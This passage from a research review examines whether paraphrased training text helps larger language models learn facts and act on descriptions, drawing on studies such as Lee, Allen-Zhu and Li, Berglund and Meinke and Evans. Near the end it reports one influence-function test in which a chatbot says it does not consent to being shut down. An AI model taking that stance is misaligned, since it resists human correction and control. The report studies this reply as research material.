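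The effect of repetition on larger models depends on how much text they train on. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text up to seven times within web text. When models of all sizes trained on the same total amount of text, the best number of repeats fell towards one as model size increased. When the total grew in proportion to model size, as it usually does in practice, the best number rose slightly.

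Li and colleagues gave the larger models more unique text in the repeated field, which someone with a fixed set of documents can't do, so this result may be less encouraging for large models than it looks. Sedova's German experiments are closer to that person's situation because they kept the German collection at 50 million tokens. The best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. If those shares apply to full training runs, which were about 100 tokens per parameter, both work out to roughly 20 repeats, so the larger model tolerated about as many as the smaller one.

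A small collection of repeated documents is also less likely to damage the model's other abilities. In Hernandez's calculation, memorising a tenth of the tokens lowers the average error by up to 0.2, enough to offset a large loss of general ability. If the repeated documents make up 0.1% of the tokens, memorising them lowers the average error by only 0.002, which can offset only a small loss.

### Teaching a large model a small body of text

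Fine-tuning a model only on the target documents resembles repeating a whole corpus, because no fresh text offsets the repeats. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on a million tokens has 70,000 parameters per unique token, while Lovelace's models had at most about 20 per unique token. Lovelace's formula would predict an enormous penalty at the higher ratio, but there is little reason to trust it so far outside the data. The formula also describes models trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained model has already learned the language before fine-tuning begins.

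Spreading the documents through general text is safer. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a model whose pretraining text included 5% music data had seen that data more than 33 times before fine-tuning began. It still overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model that had not been trained on the data before. But if the documents make up too small a share of the text, the model may learn nothing from them, as Gu's biography experiments showed. The minimum share is lower for larger models, so the documents can be diluted more.

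These experiments don't show how many repeats are best for teaching facts, because they measure error on unseen text of the same kind. A developer who wants the model to know what particular documents state might accept some overfitting in exchange for reliable recall. The repeats aren't worth that overfitting if they only help the model memorize the documents' wording.

### Why variety could matter more at scale

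Once a model predicts a passage almost perfectly, it learns little from another identical copy. The training signal for the correct next token is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token, so the signal is fifty times weaker at a probability of 99% than at 50%. A paraphrase produces a stronger signal because it expresses the same content in words the model still predicts poorly.

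Suppose a small model stops learning from a fixed wording after 40 exposures and a large one after 10 (invented numbers). If both get 40 identical copies, the small model learns from all of them, while the large one gains almost nothing from the last 30. Replacing those 30 with paraphrases or auxiliary views would help the large model more than the small one. On this argument, variety becomes more valuable as models grow, even though larger models learn more from each exposure.

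Two results offer indirect support. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1% of web pages by quality with using a broader, slightly worse selection. After 30 billion tokens, the error was 2.80 with the narrow selection and 2.33 with the broader one. But the broader selection contained new information as well as new wording. Kim and colleagues came closer to isolating wording. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model outperformed the first, even though the generated text drew on no other source. Neither experiment tested whether the benefit of variety grows with model size.

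There are also reasons to doubt the argument. Paraphrases may also become less useful with repetition, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which texts with the same meaning caused overfitting. Regularisation keeps a fixed wording useful for longer. And a model may not stop learning from a text within a realistic number of exposures. Chang's 7-billion-parameter model was still learning from its tenth exposure to a passage.

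Whether saturation matters therefore depends on how many exposures the developer plans to use. If a large model can learn a fact from three, it may never see the same wording often enough for saturation to be a problem, but if the developer plans fifty, most of the identical copies could be wasted.

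## Do paraphrases matter less for larger models?

Paraphrases probably don't matter less for larger models, at least up to 32 billion parameters, and none of the experiments compares sizes above that. In most experiments that vary model size, larger models gain at least as much from varied text as smaller ones do. But the advantage of paraphrases over plain repetition depends heavily on how many exposures the model gets and how much other text is in each batch.

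Paraphrases might matter less for larger models because a larger model learns more from each exposure. It may be able to answer "Who set up Kelvane's seed bank?" after reading only that Maarten founded it. If so, paraphrasing would be a workaround for the weaknesses of small models. But the saturation argument in the previous section implies that variety will matter more as models grow, because a large model learns all it can from a fixed wording sooner.

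### Stating the claim so that it can fail

To test the claim, researchers could teach the same facts to models of several sizes in two ways, once with a single wording repeated and once with many wordings. Both versions should contain the same number of tokens about the facts, which makes this a token-matched comparison. The gain from variety for a model with N parameters is then:

gain(N) = score with varied text − score with repeated text

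If paraphrases matter less for larger models, gain(N) should shrink as N grows. Matching the amount of training text is important because a developer who adds ten paraphrases to a document without removing anything trains the model on about eleven times as much text. The model would probably learn more even if the additions were identical copies.

The answer can also depend on how we measure the gain. The scores in this table are invented:

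| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with repeated text | 40% | 80% |
| Score with varied text | 60% | 88% |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 8 |
| Share of errors removed | 33% | 40% |
| Increase in the odds of a right answer | 2.25 times | 1.83 times |

Variety helps the small model more when measured by odds, and much more in percentage points, but it removes a slightly larger share of the large model's errors. A developer who needs a reliable model would care most about the remaining errors, while percentage points would matter to one who wants as many right answers as possible.

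Another measure, closer to the subject of this report, is how many exposures to a fixed wording would give the same score as ten exposures to varied wordings. Lu and Zhang used this measure, the exposure multiplier, to compare numerical precisions. Most of the experiments below report accuracy or log probability, so we can't calculate the multiplier from their results.

### Why developers paraphrase

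The best-known evidence that paraphrasing helps comes from small models trained from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li again used biographies of invented people, this time 100,000, and each biography stated six facts, one per sentence. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, then tested them on questions about the other half. They varied the biographies but kept the training settings the same.

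| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Rewording alone produced less than half of the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% that people often cite as the benefit of paraphrasing. Changing the order of the facts helped more.

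Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to how the models stored the facts. They trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from a model's internal values at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer nearly 100% of the time at the words just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had learned which employer follows a particular birth date, city, university and degree. A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could identify almost every fact as soon as the name had appeared.

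A larger network didn't remove the need for variety. Models with 124, 302 and 682 million parameters all memorised the single biographies almost perfectly and still failed on the questions. The largest had nearly 7,000 parameters per person and had trained on each biography 1,350 times. A follow-up with 1 billion parameters and 20 million people gave similar results. This makes sense if the problem is a shortcut, because once a model of any size can predict every word of a biography from the words before it, almost no error remains to train it to link the facts to the name.

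These models had trained only on biographies, though, and a pretrained model has already seen many people and places described in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much this might help by adding 100,000 other people, each with five reworded, shuffled biographies. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own text hadn't changed. The models had apparently learned to attach facts to names in general. Text about other subjects, from Wikipedia and books, did not have this effect, so the extra examples may need to resemble the target text. Without any rewording, adding questions and answers about half of the people to the original training gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half.

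So the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% is a poor estimate of how much paraphrasing would help a large pretrained model. It shows that repetition can fail completely when a model has no experience of varied descriptions. It can't show whether larger models need less variety, because the models covered a narrow range of sizes and all lacked that experience.

### Repetition that worked as well

Chang and colleagues found no such failure in pretrained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In the experiment described earlier, some invented passages appeared ten times verbatim and others in ten different wordings. Each verbatim repetition raised the probability of the right phrase more than a paraphrase did, even when the test sentence was reworded or combined several parts of the passage. The models then forgot the repeated passages faster, so the two groups were roughly level about a thousand steps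 after the last exposure.

In this experiment, paraphrases reduced the model's immediate gains in factual learning, but the reduction was small by the end of the measurements. Later researchers have cited the experiment as evidence that paraphrases reduce factual learning, which mainly describes the immediate gains.

The same data allow a rough test of whether model size matters. The table repeats the earlier estimates of how much further training would erase what the models had learned, and adds estimates for the paraphrased passages. All the estimates are for models that had already trained on about 500 billion tokens.

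| What the model had to complete | 1 billion parameters: repeated → paraphrased | 7 billion parameters: repeated → paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence from the passage | 40 → 13 billion tokens | 105 → 234 billion tokens |
| The same sentence reworded | 39 → 22 billion tokens | 95 → 87 billion tokens |
| A sentence combining several parts | 49 → 52 billion tokens | 209 → 759 billion tokens |

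I wouldn't draw any conclusion about size from these estimates. Paraphrases mostly shortened the smaller model's memory and lengthened the larger one's, which would count against the claim. But the pattern doesn't hold in the models that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, where paraphrases made the smaller model's memory of the combining sentences last about seven times as long and cut the larger model's by nearly two-thirds. The repeated and paraphrased passages also described different invented subjects, 40 in each group, so some of the differences may come from the passages themselves.

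### Four model sizes on the same documents

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on 36 documents: 12 computer science papers, 12 legal opinions and 12 medical case reports. All the documents had appeared after the models' original training data was collected, and searches of that data found no trace of them.

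Each model trained for 100 steps, with material about every document in every batch and general web text filling the rest. There were four conditions:

- **Repetition:** the original document every time.
- **Paraphrases:** the original and nine paraphrases in rotation.
- **Paraphrases plus auxiliary views:** the same rotation, along with a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page about the document.
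- **Auxiliary views only:** no original and no paraphrases.

The researchers added extra copies to the first two conditions so that all conditions had the same amount of text about the documents. By their token counts, each document in the repetition condition appeared about twice per step, or roughly 200 times in all, compared with only ten exposures in Chang's study. Text about the 36 documents made up about two-fifths of each batch.

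Lee and colleagues tested the models with incomplete sentences. In the 6,435 factual tests, the missing phrase was stated in the document. In the 430 inference tests, the reader had to work it out from one or more statements. For example, a reader might learn from one part of a paper that a quantity takes a lot of computation to estimate, and from another part that it cancels out of an equation. The missing phrase would be the name of that quantity, which the method no longer needs. The researchers also turned most of the tests into multiple-choice questions.

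Adding auxiliary views gave the 1-billion-parameter model little benefit. It helped the 7-billion-parameter model more, and the benefit kept growing with size up to 32 billion parameters, for both facts and inferences. If variety mattered less for larger models, we would expect the benefit to shrink with size. The trend appeared in both the log probability of the right phrase and how highly the models ranked its tokens. It was similar for two documents paired with blog posts and other explanations written by people, but that is too few documents to establish it.

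Training on auxiliary views alone gave the 32-billion-parameter model its best multiple-choice scores, even on facts. On sentence-completion tests, however, it led to lower fact scores than mixing those views with the original document, presumably because those tests closely follow the original wording. Developers who need a model to reproduce exact phrases therefore have reason to keep the original document in the training data.

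The model learned more facts from the auxiliary views even though they contained the answers less often. Phrases that answered the factual tests appeared 0.39 times per thousand tokens in the originals, 0.22 times in the paraphrases and 0.11 times in the auxiliary views.

### How large are the gains?

The improvements in accuracy are modest. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results when Lee and colleagues resumed its pretraining with the original settings and a batch size of 1,024.

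| Training text | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the experiment) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Repetition | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Paraphrases plus auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here. Compared with repetition, auxiliary views added about 5 points on facts and 9 on inferences, removing 8% and 15% of the errors. In another version of the experiment, with the usual smaller batches and fewer extra copies, the best and worst conditions were less than two points apart on factual questions.

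The inference results are also fairly noisy. There were only 322 multiple-choice questions, so one percentage point is about three questions. When the researchers added auxiliary views for five other models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these questions rose by 0.3 to 5.9 points. The largest of the five, Gemma-3 12B, gained only 1.2 points. Differences between model families could easily explain this small gain, but it doesn't add support for the trend with size.

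Log probabilities can overstate how much the effect matters to someone asking the model a question. In the run shown above, adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases made the right phrase in an inference test about 5.5 times as likely, but its geometric mean probability was still only about 1 in 50,000. A steadily growing gain in log probability is good evidence that larger models learn more from varied text, but it doesn't show that varied text saves them more exposures before they can answer correctly.

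### When paraphrases help

Lee and colleagues tested paraphrases in a separate experiment with six documents and smaller batches. At a batch size of 64, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on the inference tests for about 20 exposures to the original text, then got sharply worse as it overfitted. With nine paraphrases in rotation, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. Models with at least 7 billion parameters benefited from the paraphrases, but the 1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with them.

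Paraphrasing's advantage over repetition faded as the batches grew. The researchers kept the documents in every batch and enlarged the batches with general text, which also suppresses overfitting. Six documents of average length would fill about 13% of a batch of 64 sequences and 3% of a batch of 256. With batches of 256, repetition became stable and nearly matched paraphrasing on inferences. It did slightly better than paraphrasing on facts in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

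Developers often use bigger batches for bigger models, and the general text in those batches already provides some of the protection that paraphrases would. Paraphrases can therefore matter less in large-scale training, though the number of parameters has little to do with it. If the same model is later fine-tuned on a few documents in small batches, paraphrases may become useful again.

### Does batch size explain the conflict?

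Lee and colleagues use this result to reconcile the two earlier papers. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences with 512 tokens each and found a large benefit from varied text. Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sequences with 2,048 tokens each and found none. Each update in the second experiment therefore covered about 85 times as much text.

Batch size probably explains some of the conflict, but I doubt it explains most of it. The biography models trained only on biographies, so a larger batch would have contained more biographies and no general text to suppress overfitting. Their problem also differed from the collapse after 20 exposures. They never learned to retrieve facts from a name, partly because the facts always came in the same order.

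The number of exposures may explain Chang's result better. In Lee's experiment, repetition kept helping for about 20 exposures before the model got worse, but Chang and colleagues stopped at ten. Their models may not have seen the same wording often enough for paraphrases to become useful. Chang and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a batch size of 128. If small batches were enough to make paraphrases valuable, the 7-billion-parameter model should have remembered the paraphrased passages longer, but it forgot paraphrased and repeated passages at similar rates.

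An experiment that varied batch size and the number of exposures separately could settle this. It would also need some runs with a constant share of target text, because in Lee's experiment a larger batch always meant a smaller share.

### Could the learning rate create the trend?

Lee's main runs all used a peak learning rate of 0.00004, which is lower than the rates at which the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models were originally trained and slightly higher than the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model, both paraphrases and auxiliary views helped more as the learning rate increased. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest that they may have underestimated how much variety helps the two largest models.

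The same result makes the smallest model's results harder to interpret. Small models usually train best at higher learning rates than large ones, so 0.00004 may have been too low for the 1-billion-parameter model to benefit from the auxiliary views. The learning rate could therefore explain part of the difference between 1 and 7 billion parameters. It is harder to explain the growth in benefit from 7 to 32 billion this way, because the shared rate probably put the larger models at a disadvantage.

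Prior knowledge is another possible reason for the trend. Before the experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 69% of questions about the background to the documents, compared with 44% for the 1-billion-parameter model. A textbook chapter or a blog post connects a document to ideas outside it, and a model that already knows those ideas may learn more from the connections. Auxiliary views also shifted weight changes towards the middle and final layers in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not in the smallest model. This is consistent with the larger model processing the views differently, but it doesn't explain why.

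### Teaching facts to larger models

A smaller experiment on a reading-comprehension test had a similar result. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) gave Llama models 1.3 million tokens of articles, then tested them with questions about the articles. Repeating the articles improved the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rephrasings improved it by 16.6%. Among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the more capable ones gained more from the rephrased text. These results come from preliminary experiments described in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026).

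The rephrasings contained about 650 times as much text as the original articles. Few developers would produce that much for an ordinary set of documents, and we can't tell from this result how the students would compare with five or ten rephrasings each.

Learning from documents is still hard for larger models. Lee and colleagues cite a 70-billion-parameter model that recalled only 62.7% of the facts after continued pretraining on Wikipedia-style documents with elaborate rewriting. This result evidently left plenty of room for better training text at that size, though it doesn't show how much the rewriting helped.

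### Thirty-two rephrasings per document

Kim and colleagues also measured whether rephrasing helps a model predict new web text. They started with 200 million tokens of web pages and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Then they trained models with 300 million parameters on the originals, with or without the rewrites.

The comparison was fair to repetition in that the researchers tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay for the model trained only on the originals, so it repeated the text as often as was useful. Its prediction error was 3.55. With 32 rewrites per page, the error fell to 3.41, and the improvement had almost levelled off by that point. They estimated that a model without the rewrites would need 1.48 times as much original text to reach the same error.

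The rewrites also made it useful to repeat the originals more times. The best model trained on the originals for 4 epochs when each page had two rewrites, and for 16 epochs when each page had 32.

Rephrasing reduced the error of Kim and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model by at least 0.06 more than it did for their smaller model, even though the larger model already had a lower error without rephrasing. Two more elaborate methods, which combined the rephrased texts into long documents or inserted explanations between parts of the original, also helped the larger model more.

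This experiment holds the original text constant but not the total number of training tokens. It therefore addresses a slightly different question from Lee's, namely how much a developer can improve a model by rewriting a fixed collection with no limit on computing power. The researchers also tuned the larger models less thoroughly, and lower error on new web pages doesn't mean that the models remembered more facts from the originals. But repeated text starts to harm larger models sooner, as the previous section described and *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) also found between 35 and 80 million parameters. Larger models therefore probably gain more from replacing repeats with paraphrases.

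### Does the rewriting model teach the facts?

When a strong model paraphrases a document to train a weaker one, it may add knowledge of its own. The weaker model's gain might then come mostly from that knowledge rather than from the varied wording. The gain would also probably shrink as the weaker model approached the stronger one in ability, which could make paraphrasing look less useful for large models.

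The evidence suggests that this effect is small. Lee and colleagues generated auxiliary views with eleven combinations of models and settings. The 7-billion-parameter student scored between 38.5% and 40.5% on factual questions across all eleven, compared with 37.7% after paraphrases alone. The amount of text the rewriting model produced predicted the student's score, with a correlation of 0.68. The rewriting model's size and knowledge of the subject did not, and the model that knew least about the subjects produced the most effective views.

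A rewriting model can still be too weak. In the Llama experiment, text from a 1-billion-parameter model helped little and sometimes harmed the larger students, but replacing an 8-billion-parameter rewriter with a 70-billion-parameter one made little difference. Kim and colleagues list several other reports of such a limit, including *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025). These findings concern the size of the rewriter, so they don't show whether a larger student needs more or less variety.

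The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved when trained on its own rephrasings, so the rephrasings don't need to come from a more capable model. This matters for the largest models, which may have no stronger model to provide them.

### A trillion-parameter model

The largest published comparison in these sources is in the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token. Its developers took an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) and trained it further on Wikipedia text in three ways. They then tested it on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions.

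| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.94% |

Ten rephrasings beat ten passes over the original by about 5 points, which cut errors by about 7%, so rewriting can still help a model with a trillion parameters. But most of the gain appeared with a single rephrasing repeated ten times, and going from one rephrasing to ten added only 1.55 points. If the model trained only on the rewritten version in the single-rephrasing condition, variety can't explain that part of the gain. The rewritten text may have been clearer or closer to the style of the questions.

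The developers asked for different styles and perspectives, so their rephrasings probably included some auxiliary views as well as paraphrases. They reported one score per condition and didn't run the same test on a smaller model, so a 7-billion-parameter model might have gained more or less than 5 points. When they extended the method to other large collections, they rephrased each one at most twice.

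### Needing less text and needing less variety

Larger models may need less rewritten text in total but no less variety. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) studied SynthLLM, a system that turns web documents into varied training material for mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model reached its best performance with 1 trillion training tokens, while a 3-billion-parameter model needed 4 trillion. This is consistent with the general finding that larger models need less text to learn.

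But that result included no comparison with repeated text. If the larger model needed a quarter as much varied text and also a quarter as much repeated text, variety would be just as valuable at both sizes.

*Optimsyn* (2026) found what looks like the opposite trend, with the larger model benefiting more from additional examples. An 8-billion-parameter model stopped improving on most tests after about 25,000 to 30,000 machine-written examples, while a 14-billion-parameter model did best overall with 40,000, the largest number tested. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies tested different skills and used very different amounts of text, and neither isolated the effect of rewording.

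### The same budget or the same target?

Paraphrases could still matter less for larger models if the developer stops training as soon as the model has learned the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model reaches 80% recall after six identical copies of a document or five paraphrases, while a small model reaches 80% after 60 paraphrases and never reaches it with identical copies. The small model then can't reach 80% without paraphrases, while the large model needs only one more exposure without them.

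Now suppose that both models get 50 exposures. The large model reached the target more than 40 exposures ago and may have badly overfitted the fixed wording since. Paraphrases could help it more than they help the small model. Most of the experiments above resemble this second case, because they give models of every size the same large amount of text.

Paraphrases may add little to a large model's recall of facts if it will read a document only a few times. Lee's 32-billion-parameter model learned facts faster from repetition at the start of training, although varied text gave better results later. Orhan's models could complete new sentences after two or three identical exposures. However, neither result shows whether such a model could answer reworded questions equally well without paraphrases.

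Lee and colleagues tested their models throughout training, so the same design could be used to measure how many steps each model size needs to reach a fixed accuracy with repetition, paraphrases and auxiliary views. The ratios between those step counts would show directly whether varied text reduces the number of exposures needed by a smaller factor in larger models.

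## Are larger models better at acting on descriptions read in training?

In most experiments, larger models act on descriptions from their training text more often than smaller ones. But the tests cover few model sizes, the scores are low, and part of the advantage comes from larger models being better at the described tasks. Small models can often state what a description contains without acting on it, so more exposures may not close the gap.

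### Seven fictitious chatbots

Berglund and colleagues introduced this kind of test in September 2023, in the study of fictitious chatbots mentioned earlier. They invented seven chatbots, each with a task. Pangolin replies in German, for example, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of the seven chatbots' replies, and then asked each chatbot 100 questions. In a typical prompt, Pangolin had received the question "What's the weather like?" and the model had to write Pangolin's reply.

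Repeating a description in the same words taught GPT-3 almost nothing it could act on. Berglund and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 300 identical copies of each description for up to five passes, or 1,500 exposures. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and they attributed even this small difference to noise in the automatic grading. The model did better after one pass than after five.

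They then had ChatGPT write 300 rewordings of each description. After one pass over these, the same model scored 17%. Its score rose to 37% when the researchers added 50 worked examples for each of three other chatbots. Many of these examples spelled out the reasoning. In one, a chatbot called Oryx notes that it must respond in French and then does so. Without the rewordings, the worked examples didn't help.

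When the researchers reworded only 10% of the documents and repeated the rest, keeping the total the same, the model scored significantly above the untrained baseline. Each chatbot had about 30 rewordings if they were spread evenly.

Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models also failed on factual questions until their training text varied. But Berglund and colleagues compared repetition with rewording only at 175 billion parameters, so their experiment can't show whether smaller models need more variety to act on a description.

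### Two tasks behind most of the trend

The table shows the scores of four GPT-3 models that trained on the rewordings and the worked examples.

| Chatbot's task | 0.4 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed sentence | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Give a country's calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
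| Judge the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Pick out a name | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Reply in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |

Antonyms and calling codes account for about 70% of the rise in the average. Both depend on knowledge that larger models are more likely to have. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code will fail that question no matter how well it has learned Aardvark's description.

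The GPT-3 trend holds under other conditions. The largest model beat the smallest by a wide margin with each of five prompt formats, and scores also rose with size on a separate set of tasks. The evidence from LLaMA-1, the other family in the study, is weaker. Its 7 and 13 billion parameter models averaged 22% and 23% on the seven tasks in the table, and the smaller model did better on antonyms.

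Comparing the GPT-3 and LLaMA models doesn't help much, because their batch sizes were so different. The GPT-3 models trained on eight documents per update, so one pass over the 3,150 documents took nearly 400 updates. The LLaMA models trained on 512 or 1,024 documents per update, so one pass took only about three to six updates.

### Recalling a description and acting on it

The small models had more trouble acting on the descriptions than remembering them. Berglund and colleagues tested recall separately, using 50 prompts that hadn't appeared in training and checking the answers for the right keywords. With enough reworded text, even the smallest GPT-3 model recalled the descriptions about as well as possible, but the extra text did much less to improve its ability to act on them. Larger models learned both skills from less text.

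Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a document describes the Kelvane seed bank's chatbot as answering in rhyme. A small model might correctly answer a question about how the chatbot talks, but still reply in ordinary prose when prompted to respond as that chatbot. A developer who tested only recall would conclude that the training had worked. More exposures would help little if the model could already recall the description perfectly.

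Acting on a description also requires the ability to do the task. To measure that ability, Berglund and colleagues put each description in the prompt, along with examples of how to follow other instructions. Larger models did better here too, so some of the trend in the main experiment reflects general skill. As an invented example, suppose a small model does a task correctly 40% of the time with the description in the prompt and 10% after training on it, while a large model scores 80% and 20%. After training, the large model acts on the description twice as often, but each model scores a quarter of what it does with the description in the prompt.

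In the real results, this proportion showed no consistent trend with size. Every model did worse when the description came from training than when it was in the prompt. This gap widened between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, because the extra size improved the model's ability to follow a description in the prompt more than its ability to follow one from training.

### Combining two documents

Berglund and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin and others stated that Pangolin answers in German. The documents expressed each fact in many wordings. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant, so the model had to combine the two facts without writing out the step between them. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model had the best score, 9%, and most scores were near zero on every task except replying in German.

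GPT-3 models answered most of the questions in German with one of the prompts. This is strange, because they never did so in an easier version of the task with a different prompt. A model that scores zero may therefore have learned the description, but the prompt didn't get the model to use it. This makes it hard to say how many exposures a model needs before it can act on a description.

These results are also a poor guide to current models. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the versions in this experiment had not been trained to follow instructions. The tasks were familiar, such as replying in German, so the models didn't have to learn a new skill from its description. Diluting the descriptions with other text may not be much of a problem, however. When Berglund and colleagues mixed in general web text until it made up 80% of the training documents, scores fell only modestly.

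### When examples point the other way

In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) found that size made much less difference. They trained models to write short profiles of teachers from different countries. In the examples, about 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women, or the other way round. For a few countries with no examples, the training text included descriptions that contradicted the pattern, such as a statement that almost all teachers in Italy are women. The researchers then measured how far these descriptions shifted the models' predictions.

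The next table gives the shifts in nats, the change in the natural logarithm of the odds. If the examples alone lead a model to predict a female teacher 20% of the time, a shift of 0.52 nats raises that to about 30%. A model that followed the descriptions completely would predict one about 90% of the time, a shift of roughly 3.6 nats.

| Model | Asked about the country | Asked about its capital city |
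|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 0.46 |

Making GPT-3 more than 400 times larger raised the shift from 0.31 to 0.52, or from a probability of about 25% to about 30%. The smaller Llama 2 model shifted nearly three times as much as the largest GPT-3 model. The two differed in their original training and probably in their fine-tuning settings, and these differences evidently mattered more than size. Meinke and Evans found no clear trend with size, though they had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions.

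The largest GPT-3 model had a bigger advantage over the smaller ones when the prompt named a country's capital instead of the country. These prompts require an extra step, because the model has to apply a statement about Italy to a teacher from Rome. This result fits the chatbot experiment, where size helped more with using a description than with remembering it. But the advantage appears at only one model size, and some of the smaller effects in the study weren't statistically significant.

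The contradiction between descriptions and examples may explain why the results differ from Berglund's. A larger model may learn more from both, so the two gains could partly cancel. The training text also gave little evidence that the descriptions were accurate. When Meinke and Evans added other descriptions that correctly matched the examples, the shift in the smallest GPT-3 model doubled to 0.61. The shifts in the four GPT-3 models then ranged from 0.50 to 0.64, with almost no trend by size. A small model may therefore make better use of a description if the rest of its training text contains evidence that such descriptions are accurate.

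Even the larger shifts can be too small to notice in practice. In a separate test, Meinke and Evans trained a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on examples of refusing to give medical advice. They also included variously worded statements that it should give advice about certain body parts. The statements raised the odds of giving advice by 0.58 nats. That would raise a 1% chance to about 1.8%, although the paper gives 3%.

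### Working out a description from examples

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse task, in which models trained on examples and had to infer the description behind them. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 trained on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between known cities and an unnamed city, labeled with a code such as "City 50337". No single statement was enough to identify the unnamed city. When asked for its name, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

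They trained GPT-4 on the same data as GPT-3.5 for four of their five tasks, and it did better on all four. On three of these, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, such as predicting coin flips, but it was better at drawing conclusions from what it had learned and using them to answer new kinds of question. This resembles the gap between recalling a description and acting on it in the chatbot experiment.

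The comparison probably doesn't exaggerate GPT-4's advantage, because Treutlein and colleagues chose the training settings using only GPT-3.5. But OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the two models, and they may also differ in design and in how OpenAI's service fine-tunes them. The researchers therefore conclude only that this ability may improve with scale.

These experiments used plenty of data and weren't designed to find the minimum needed. In the most demanding task, up to 32,000 training examples were relevant to a single test question. Some tasks require a minimum number of examples regardless of model size. For example, distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. A larger model could get closer to that number but couldn't reliably go below it. A written description has no such limit,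 since one sentence can state the coin's bias exactly.

### Documents related by theme

A larger model may also be able to learn from documents that are less obviously related to the prompt. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimated which training documents contribute most to a given output in models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which approximate how the output would change if a particular text appeared in the training data one more time.

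In one test, a chatbot replied that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject; one was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the reply but were related to it in theme. They included a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer asks its departing crew for an explanation, and a story about a man struggling to survive in the desert.

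If this pattern is general, the same collection of text contains more useful exposures for a larger model. Articles about other German-speaking assistants might make a large model more likely to reply in German, but a search for documents that mention Pangolin would miss them. Keyword counts would then make the larger model appear to learn from fewer exposures than it did.

The method is too approximate to settle the question. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it describes only small changes around the final weights, so it probably misses larger reorganisations during training. They also searched only a fraction of the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its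 behaviour.

### Facts that work in only one direction

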